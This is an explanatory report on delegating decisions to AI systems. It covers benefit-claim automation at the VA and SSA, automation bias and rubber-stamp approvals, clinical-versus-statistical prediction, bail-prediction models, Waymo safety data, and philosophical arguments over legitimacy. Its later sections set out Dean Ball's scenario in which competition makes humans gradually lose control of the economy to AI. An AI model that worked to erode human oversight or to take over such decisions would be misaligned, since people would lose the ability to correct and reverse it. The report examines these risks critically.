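# Handing decisions over to AI: the pressure in the US technology sector and the ideas behind it

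## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Handing a decision to an AI system means letting software make a decision that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a bank should grant a loan or whether a government should pay a disability benefit. Organisations mostly do this because the software is cheaper or faster than the staff. Some people in the US technology sector argue, predict or assume that AI systems will take over more and more of the decisions that run companies, governments and economies. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies quarrelled in public over which of them believed this.

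Handing a decision to an AI system can mean delegation or a handover. In this report, delegation means letting an AI system decide or act while people can still check the result and take it back. A handover means giving AI systems lasting authority over decisions that people can no longer take back in practice.

### Some basic terms

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems, built around one or more AI models, that take actions within some environment, for example by browsing websites or running code. The paper treats an agent's autonomy, meaning how far its developers designed it to run without user involvement, as separate from its capability. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. So even when a system becomes good at something, people still have to decide how much they should leave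 to it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds self-improvement to the definition. Many people in the industry expect to build such a system soon, but the essay on AI as "normal technology" in the newsletter AI Snake Oil calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes it more simply as getting them to do what humans ask. Human oversight is people's practical ability to inspect, correct and stop a system, and it matters most when alignment has failed or nobody can tell whether it has. Lawmakers rely heavily on oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Article 22 of the EU's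 data protection regulation and Article 14 of its AI Act, and describes oversight as the safeguard on which every regime relies.

### Four degrees

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and driverless cars have a scale of their own. For decisions about people, four degrees are enough:

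1. The system advises, and a person decides.
2. The system acts after a person approves.
3. The system acts, and a person can reverse it.
4. The system decides, and nobody can reverse it in practice.

The first three are delegation, and the fourth becomes a handover once the arrangement lasts. Feng and colleagues divide the range into five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These levels suit someone who asks an agent for a research report. They fit a benefits office less well, because the claimant has the most at stake there but never asked the software for anything. The claimant needs to know whether anyone can still undo the result.

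### One claim, four ways

When a warehouse worker who has hurt her back applies for a disability benefit, somebody has to gather her medical records, judge whether the injury meets the legal standard, determine the date from which she qualifies and calculate the payment. The US Social Security Administration handles millions of disability claims a year, using a process that the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes as complex and multi-step.

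At the first degree, the software might summarise her records or estimate the odds that she qualifies, but the official still reads the file, decides and writes the reasons. The Social Security Administration (2024) describes a predictive model of roughly this kind. It identifies new applications that are highly likely to be approved and whose medical evidence is easy to get, so that staff can take them first. The model doesn't approve applications, but it affects the order in which staff review them, which matters a good deal to applicants near the end of the queue.

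At the second degree, the software drafts the whole decision, including the amount and the letter, and nothing happens until the official approves it. The official now checks decisions instead of making them, and must spot a wrong draft and refuse to sign it. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to former soldiers, do overrule their software. Claims processors overrode its warnings and calculations about 50,800 times in six months of 2024, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026). The office also estimated that 9,900 overrides were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification, so a human veto does not guarantee a better answer.

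At the third degree, the software decides, pays and sends the letter. An official looks at the case only if the claimant complains or an audit happens to select it. VA already works this way for one benefit, a monthly payment to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The system is old-fashioned software that extracts data from scanned documents and applies predefined rules. It grants claims that meet all the rules with no human involvement and, sensibly, sends the rest to a person, so the software never turns anyone down.

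The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that the system granted 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024, and that the evidence supported most of these decisions. But nearly all the decisions or letters had at least one legal or procedural defect, and at least 2 percent led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. WFDD (2026) reported that in one case the system granted the benefit because the veteran had service-connected hypertension, although the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

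The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can still correct a mistake like that, but only if somebody notices it. In April 2020, an analyst reported that the automated decisions did not list all the evidence. VA closed the report the same month, and auditors found the same fault years later. VA's checklist for reviewing automated decisions left out several things that the law requires in the letters.

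At the fourth degree, the worker with the bad back gets a refusal that she cannot undo, even if no statute makes it final. She may have a right of appeal on paper, but she cannot tell from her letter which evidence counted, and the official who hears the appeal works from the same machine-made summary. The official's colleagues who could assess a back injury from scratch have left. Even if she wins, she may already have lost her home. The official's remaining work is to explain the outcome and pass on complaints. At the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. In a benefits office, that switch would stop everybody's payments, so it is hard to imagine anyone pressing it.

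### How approval becomes a formality

An office can reach the fourth degree without choosing to. It starts with a rule that a person must approve every decision, but then both the approvals and the appeals become formalities.

Backlogs are part of the problem because they leave officials less time for each file. VA had 600,000 claims pending at the time of a congressional hearing covered in FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. At the hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and punished staff who missed production standards. An official with sixteen files in an eight-hour day can spend half an hour on each, but one with eighty files has only six minutes. A tired official with a quota will agree with the AI system if agreeing takes a click and disagreeing takes a written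 explanation.

People also hand decisions over through habit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number.

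Better software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen two hundred correct drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. People can also trust software too much when it doesn't look clever. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of Avola, a real decision-support tool for benefit caseworkers. In this scenario, caseworkers trust the tool because it seems merely to apply the law, miss a failed database check, and refuse an eligible person.

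The AI company Anthropic has measured this habit among programmers rather than caseworkers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. These are Anthropic's own data in support of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. In response to the finding, the company made an automated check the default in place of most human approvals, because approval given by reflex is useless and that becomes an argument for dropping it.

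Empty approval alone moves an office only from the second degree to the third, because an appeal can still undo what the machine in effect decided. To go past the third degree, appeals have to fail too. Social Security's appeals are already slow, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. International Business Times UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* reports that pending disability hearings rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 in the year to September 2026. If claimants refused by a machine have to wait in a queue like that, and their refusal letters leave out the evidence, many will never get a person to look at their case again.

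This slide is only a tendency. The same Anthropic users who approve single commands with little scrutiny reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that people still exercise judgement when requests are few and important. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked wrong. One known way to reduce overreliance is to require officials to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, but in research that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites, people preferred designs without this requirement.

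### Doing a task and ruling over people

Public debate about AI tends to confuse how completely the software does a task with how much authority over other people the task carries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained of this in a post of 25 November 2026 that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said his view was mixed on AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

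The two dimensions can vary independently. Software that writes a whole computer game without help has fully automated the task but has no power over anyone. A risk score given to a judge automates very little, since the judge still hears the case and passes sentence, yet it can affect whether someone goes to jail.

But some cases are harder than Amodei's examples. Deciding a disability claim, for instance, is a specific task that software can do from start to finish, but it is also an exercise of state power over a person who had no say in the matter. Much of government consists of such tasks. If officials automate enough of them to the fourth degree, AI systems will be governing without anyone having decided to hand over governance.

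Authority also raises the question of legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others, as distinct from skill at deciding. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on whether the person affected by a decision keeps room to "understand, question, and reshape" it. A system that judged every back injury correctly could still leave the claimant without that room.

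### The people and the evidence

Five groups take part in this argument. Laboratory leaders, such as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, run the companies or divisions that build the most capable systems. Safety researchers study how those systems could go wrong, often as employees of the same companies. Investors fund the companies and want a return. Accelerationist writers want technology and capitalism to speed up. Officials make the rules and also buy and run systems like VA's. These groups overlap. For example, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote of accelerationists inside the White House.

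There are four kinds of evidence about what these people want. The first is published doctrine, which is an essay, book or policy in which authors set out a position at length. It shows what they will defend in public, in their own words, but not whether their colleagues agree or whether anyone acts on it.

A recorded statement, such as a speech or testimony, proves that a named person told a particular audience a particular thing. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. He might say otherwise in private, since a chief executive has customers and regulators to think of. A statement can also cover less than it seems to. A VA official told the congressional hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That can be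 true even if survivors' claims, which are for a different benefit, go through without an employee.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the news site Axios relied on unnamed sources when it reported that some Anthropic employees believe humans "will and should" hand over authority. Anthropic disputed the portrayal, and Axios stood by it. Unnamed sources can reveal what people will not say under their own names, but readers cannot check who they are, how many there are or what they stand to gain. On its own, the report therefore establishes only that some people told a journalist about this belief.

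What an organisation builds, buys or switches on is the best evidence of what is happening, but it is poor evidence of the organisation's motives. A 2022 law required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to plan for automation that "should not be end-to-end". The plan VA sent to Congress did not disclose that some survivors' claims were already being processed with no human involvement, and auditors had to examine the system itself to set out how it worked. VA wanted faster payments, and none of this shows that anyone there believes in rule by machines.

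For all four kinds, predicting that a handover will happen is different from advocating it. Elon Musk has said for over a decade that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, which NDTV Profit reasonably reads as a warning. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" and told Axios that people who hold it "don't always think it's good", though some do. "AI as Normal Technology" is unusually clear on this point because it labels its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

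Most sources are less careful to separate the belief that AI should take over decisions from the prediction that it will. Axios's follow-up story, which appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), described the view inside Anthropic both as the belief that humanity "should surrender some decision-making power" and as the belief that AI "will take over decision-making functions". Someone could hold the second belief and be horrified by the first. The critics' label "handoverism" makes the distinction even less clear. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* uses it for planning to let AIs take charge, and argues that most AI companies and their leaders know this is a bad solution but have no better one. A person in that position expects a handover and dislikes it, but may still be helping to bring it about.

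## The argument that the better decider should decide

People who want AI to take over important decisions often start from driverless cars. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the Axios story behind the quarrel of November 2026, Amodei and others reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Amodei has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he rejects the idea that it should govern.

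The argument is decades older than the companies now quarrelling about it. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. In some domain, AI systems make measurably better decisions than people.
2. Keeping people in charge there costs lives or welfare.
3. Those who decide worse, at such a cost, should step back and let the better decider decide.
4. The same reasoning extends from driving to medicine, the allocation of resources and government.

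Even if all four premises are true, they support only delegation, and a handover needs some further reason.

For driving, the argument depends almost entirely on whether AI performs better (premise 1), since almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are good. In medicine it also depends mostly on performance, because patients and doctors broadly agree on what a cure is, and a patient can refuse treatment. But a program that reads X-rays well may be bad at judging when to stop chemotherapy, so each task needs its own evidence.

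For allocating resources, the argument depends on the claim that human decisions waste welfare (premise 2). Judging that claim for housing or public money requires a definition of welfare, and people disagree about how to define it. For government, the argument depends on the claim that worse deciders should step back (premise 3), because that claim raises the question of legitimacy.

### Formulas against experts

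The longest record of machines outperforming people comes from psychology, and most of it involves nothing anyone would now call AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and in the statistical method a formula combines them. The formula equalled or beat the expert in all of the roughly 20 comparisons that existed by then, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

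The formulas were often crude. In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, favoured each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists who also made forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

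In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a scale of 30 weighted items correctly identified 85 percent of the patients who would not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49 percent. Many of the items were psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The psychiatrists' observations were evidently useful, but adding them up with weights produced better predictions than discussing them at a staff conference.

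Grove and colleagues later published a meta-analysis in 2000 of every comparison they could find since the 1920s, which Grove and Meehl summarise. It covered 136 studies of outcomes as different as medical diagnoses, parole violations and bankruptcies. The researchers counted a difference only if it was at least about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. In most studies the expert had information that the formula lacked, and the formula never had more than the expert. Training and experience made little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods more accurate, though only "somewhat".

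Almost half of the 136 studies were therefore draws. Grove and Meehl count draws in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

Grove and Meehl also answer the complaint that statistics ignore the individual. In their example, a mad dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and offers a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and another holding five. The prisoner will play only once but would still be foolish to ignore the odds. A clinician who ignores the better predictor makes a similar choice on a patient's behalf, so Grove and Meehl regard it as an ethical failing, which is an early form of premise 2.

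The finding may not extend to every kind of decision. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) points out that Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers score the predictions only on average. Predicting whether a parolee will reoffend fits this description well, but designing a parole system doesn't. Grove and colleagues also left out some studies in which experts could decline to make a prediction, because the experts could have skipped the hard cases. That was fair for a comparison, but an official who finds a real case puzzling can ask for another medical report.

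Meehl gave an example of what a formula can miss. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and someone learns that he has broken his leg, they should ignore the formula. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions, which makes them less accurate.

### Judges and bail

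Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) asked whether a machine-learning model could have made this decision better than judges did for roughly 750,000 New York City defendants between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained the model to predict that risk.

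The researchers could not simply score the model's choices against the judges', because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Instead, they used the differences between judges, since courts assigned cases more or less at random and some judges released far more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they could see how those people behaved, and had the model choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. Then they compared the model's results with the stricter judge's.

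In these simulations, the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. The researchers also checked whether judges might have had good reasons that the model ignored, such as a wish to avoid racial disparities or a greater concern about violent crime, and found that the model could reduce both of these too.

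Those impressive numbers depend on courts doing what the model recommends. In practice, judges given risk scores have behaved differently. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased.

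Nobody in Kentucky tested the score without a judge, so the evidence there doesn't show that the state should take the judges out. A supporter of handing over can still argue that it should, because the judges wasted the score's information. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a risk score in a Wisconsin county that came closer to testing this. The score did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and the researchers estimated that replacing the judges with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate.

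A model like the one from New York might do better than the simple scoring tools that Kentucky and Wisconsin used. But no court has run that model in place of its judges, so the gains of 24.7 and 41.9 percent come only from simulations.

### Driverless cars

The evidence on driving is much better because driverless cars are already on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 of them in more than ten US cities.

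The main peer-reviewed study of crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo backed the study, and its researchers worked on it. They compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the rates of police-reported crashes by human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar roads and in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes between vehicles at intersections in which an injury was reported was 96 percent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher in any of the eleven crash types.

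Waymo has since published figures for 271 million miles up to June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

Outsiders have checked part of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as an independent nonprofit, is funded by car insurers, who have a stake in knowing what crashes cost but don't sell robotaxis. The institute's study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed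 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven much less, it was 4 percent above the human rate. The overall figure is based on 64 driverless crashes, which the researchers chose by reading companies' incident reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

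Some features of the comparison make Waymo look worse relative to human drivers, and others make it look better. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, so police records make people look safer than they are. But Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8 percent for human drivers, and that the average driver includes drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo would have a harder time beating an attentive, sober driver in a new car with automatic braking.

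Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because a car with nobody in it has no occupants to hurt, however well or badly it drives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66 percent of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only cars with passengers. By this reckoning, empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity.

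Jang also found a problem with having the companies write the incident reports. An AI model that read their accounts recognised the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where data on the point of contact showed that it was.

Even after these deductions, the case for premise 1 is strong in the places and conditions where Waymo drives. Premise 2 also has serious supporters. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths human drivers cause.

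There is less evidence about deaths than about injuries. US roads have a little over one death per hundred million miles driven, so ordinary driving over Waymo's 271 million miles would have led to about three deaths, too few for a comparison to reveal much. Teoh and colleagues also limit their results to the vehicles they studied, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that federal data are too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Measurement has to continue because next year's software may drive differently.

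### When people disagree about "better"

Even in driving, supposedly the easy case, how well a car performs depends on what people decide to count. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but lists what that result leaves out: Waymos that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or park in bike lanes. It also cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Cities that agree on these facts could still reach different decisions, since one that cares most about injuries should welcome Waymos, while one that cares most about congestion might not.

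In bail decisions, someone has to decide how many people a county may jail to prevent one missed court date. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this question by holding either jailing or missed court dates constant and reducing the other. But a court that adopted the model would have to choose a balance between the two, and data about defendants could not settle that choice.

Budget decisions are even harder to judge. A forecast about a parolee can be checked within a few years. But if a city spends its money on a hospital instead of a school, people who know everything that happened afterward can still disagree about whether it chose correctly. Without an agreed measure of success, nobody can show that an AI system allocates resources better, and the comparison between formulas and experts doesn't help.

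The best answer to this is to separate values from facts. Robyn Dawes discusses an example in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). The Denver police wanted a new type of bullet with more stopping power, and opponents feared worse injuries. Researchers had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, likely injury and danger to bystanders. City officials and others, who knew less about bullets, said how much each consideration should matter. The researchers then used a formula that gave the experts' ratings equal weights, and found a bullet better than the old one. Much of the dispute, which had looked like a clash of values, came from asking people to judge bullets as a whole.

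An AI system could take on the experts' part of that work in many fields, and probably should. People would still set the weights, so this is an argument for delegation. Setting the weights also gets harder as decisions get larger. Denver had three considerations to weigh, whereas a national budget has thousands. Voters often discover what they care about only when, for example, a clinic is about to close. If people let the AI system infer the weights from their behaviour, they hand over the part of the decision that no accuracy test covers.

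Supporters can fairly reply that human officials allocate money under the same disagreements, also without an agreed measure of success, and often do it badly. But without such a measure, supporters cannot show that AI performs better, and the question becomes who has the right to choose.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) implies that governing better would not give an AI system the right to govern, even if everyone accepted the standards by which it was judged. Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that political decisions can be better or worse by some independent standard, that some people know that standard better than others, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor,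 for example, may know exactly what her neighbour should eat without having the right to order him to eat it.

Estlund argues that because governments compel people to obey, the basis of their authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Any proposal to put a particular group of experts in charge will fail this test, because reasonable people can suspect the experts of biases that nobody has yet identified. Estlund was writing about educated voters, but the objection easily extends to AI, since a reasonable person could doubt a company's choice of training data or its account of its own test results.

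In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan accepts that knowledge alone gives nobody the right to rule. But he argues that citizens have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, just as a defendant has a complaint against a jury that ignored the evidence. On this view, a disability claimant might say that the state wrongs her by leaving her case to an official who makes far more mistakes than the available software.

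This argument is strong for individual cases with clear rules. It is weaker for government as a whole, because competence is only a minimum standard for holding power. Brennan's principle can disqualify a careless jury, but it doesn't give the jury's power to whoever weighs evidence best. Someone would still have to justify giving that power to the AI system.

Emergencies are another difficulty for Estlund. In his own example, a flight attendant starts giving orders after a plane crash to get people to safety. Estlund argues that her authority binds even a passenger who refuses to accept it, because refusing is wrong. An AI system that directed an evacuation well might have authority in the same way. That would cover many of the "life-critical" cases, although the flight attendant's authority ends once everyone is safe.

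Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, similarly distinguishes individuals who choose to hand over specific decisions from "a tiny group of technologists making that choice for everyone". It grants that if robot surgeons were better in every way, letting humans operate could become unethical. But good results for patients who agreed to robot surgery would not mean that the public had agreed to hand over decisions.

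John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), modelled on Estlund's argument, raises a different objection, about how decisions are made under "algocracy", his word for government by algorithm. He thinks a public decision is legitimate partly because the people it affects can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms may find patterns that no person can follow, so decisions can become more accurate but harder to understand. Danaher considers banning such systems, having people review their work, and finding ways for people to keep up with them. Reviewers who can't follow the reasoning can do little more than check whether the answer looks odd, and Danaher concludes that none of the three remedies is likely to succeed without giving up other things people value.

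One could answer that human minds are not very transparent either. Grove and Meehl write of the "subjective equation" in each practitioner's head, which nobody can inspect. A judge who has just refused bail cannot say how much the defendant's age counted, but a researcher can find out how much age counts in a formula by changing it and running the formula again. The formulas that beat the experts were also often easy to understand, and a parolee in 1928 could have checked his own score by hand.

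So accuracy and openness can go together, at least in the kind of problem Meehl studied, and a government worried about algocracy could insist on formulas like these. But the systems now in dispute are large neural networks, which nobody can check by hand, so their supporters can't answer Danaher by pointing to simple formulas.

### One fault, a thousand cases

The performance argument compares error rates, which can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose an office has 1,000 benefit claims to decide. Its officials err on 4 percent of them, independently of one another, so the expected number of errors is 40. An AI system normally errs on 1 percent, also independently, but has a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every decision wrong, perhaps because it has misread a new rule. Its expected number of errors is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 20.

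| | Human officials | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 40 | About 20 |
| Usual range | About 28 to 52 | About 4 to 16 |
| Chance that every case is wrong | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

If every wrong decision does the same harm, the office should choose the AI system, which halves the expected errors. But if the chance of a shared fault is above about 3 percent, the officials make fewer errors on average. The officials are also the better choice if 1,000 errors at once do more than about three times the harm of 1,000 scattered ones. That could easily happen, because an appeals office that copes with 40 wrong refusals might collapse under 1,000, and every claimant would then wait for months without money.

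An ordinary trial would probably miss the problem. In 99 trials out of 100, the system would make about ten errors in its 1,000 claims and look four times as good as the staff. To rule out a 3 percent chance of a shared fault per batch with 95 percent confidence, the office would need about 100 batches without one, because 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. The batches would also have to be independent. Running the same software in 100 offices on the same morning would be closer to one test than to 100. Similarly, Waymo's millions of miles are better evidence about everyday crashes than about a fault that one software update could introduce to its whole fleet.

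The example favors the officials. Real officials follow the same manual and may share the same prejudices, so their errors also cluster. Another advantage of software is that one correction can fix every future case, but somebody has to notice the fault and act, which can take a long time, as VA's automated letters show.

Noticing a shared fault need not take much work. An official could re-examine ten random claims from each batch before the letters go out. Normally she would find an error in about one batch out of ten. If the shared fault strikes, all ten claims will be wrong, and the office can stop the batch and redo it. The expected number of errors then falls from about 20 to about 10. For this to work, the office has to keep somebody who can assess a claim without the machine's summary and who has the power to stop the machine. A handover would remove that power and, in this example,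 double the expected number of errors.

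## How competition pushes people out of decisions

A benefits office that has an official recheck ten claims in each batch pays for the official's time and sends its letters later. It can accept this because its claimants have nowhere else to go. But a company has rivals, and if customers can't see the errors a reviewer catches, a rival with no reviewer looks cheaper and faster. So competition can push people out of decisions even when nobody in the market believes machines should be in charge.

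People who build AI see this pressure too. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's view that companies trying to prevent a handover must account for competitive pressures, and for accidental transfers of control as well as deliberate ones. thezvi quotes a stronger claim from an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon. Roon's impression, which is not a measured result, is that organisations converge on "giving more of oneself" to the machine future whatever their original goal, and that betting on that future has been the best predictor of success for decades.

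### A company that runs without people

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball described how competition pushes people out of decisions. His phrase "silent consensus" became part of the executives' quarrel. OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily the company's.

Ball asks his audience to imagine a company that needs almost no human labour. Its AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and manufacture the goods. He supposes that it does all this better than its human competitors, even when they use AI. That last condition matters because a firm has a commercial reason to keep a person as long as a person working with AI does better than AI alone.

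Ball argues that once people only slow a business down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". They still own the shares and collect the profits, so at first they lose nothing they would miss. This is delegation as long as they can take the decisions back. It becomes a handover when doing so would ruin them, because an owner who brings back human approval loses customers to competitors who don't.

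The same thing then happens across the global economy. Each owner makes a sensible decision about one company, but together they give up human primacy over commerce, and the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Unlike the previous step, this one requires machines to have money to spend, since they can't create market demand without it. Companies could meet that requirement by letting their systems decide how much computing power and electricity to buy, and from whom, even if no legislature granted property rights to software.

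Ball calls what follows "anyone's guess". People might live very well if the machines hold them in high regard. A few people might hold extraordinary wealth and power, or everyone might lose influence together. Humans lose their primacy in all of these outcomes.

Ball says that people in the industry mostly whisper this expectation or leave it unsaid, so it is hard to check how common it is. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at one of the big AI laboratories who told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. She doesn't name him, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the silent consensus. The competitive pressure doesn't depend on how common the expectation is, because an owner who finds the idea repugnant faces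 the same rivals as one who welcomes it.

### Ball's case for resisting

Ball wants people to resist. In a review attacking his lecture, the Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, reports that he told his audience to find the loss of human primacy outrageous. He argues that people should keep control of society and civilisation because they built them. He would let AI systems join the conversation, but only if they accept that it is a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

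This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it applies even if AI outperforms people at everything. But it can be challenged, because building something doesn't always bring a permanent right to run it. Many company founders, for example, have lost control of the companies they started.

By the reviewer's account, Ball thinks the main way to resist this outcome is to stop creating AI systems that could cause it. That would involve tighter rules on data, clearer limits on what AI systems may do, and restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, even if this compromises some liberal principles. Ball also raised the possibility of nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he feared that bans would drive development underground, as they did with drugs. These remedies fit his view that competition is the cause. If it is, a company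 that holds back alone loses business to the others, so any limit has to cover all of them.

The Harvard Salient objects that this would create a monopoly, presumably including Ball's own employer, and that taxpayers would end up paying it to behave well. The reviewer is inferring the monopoly, but the worry is serious. Ending the competition would remove the pressure by concentrating power in very few people, and if Ball is right about the industry, many of those people already accept the outcome he wants to prevent.

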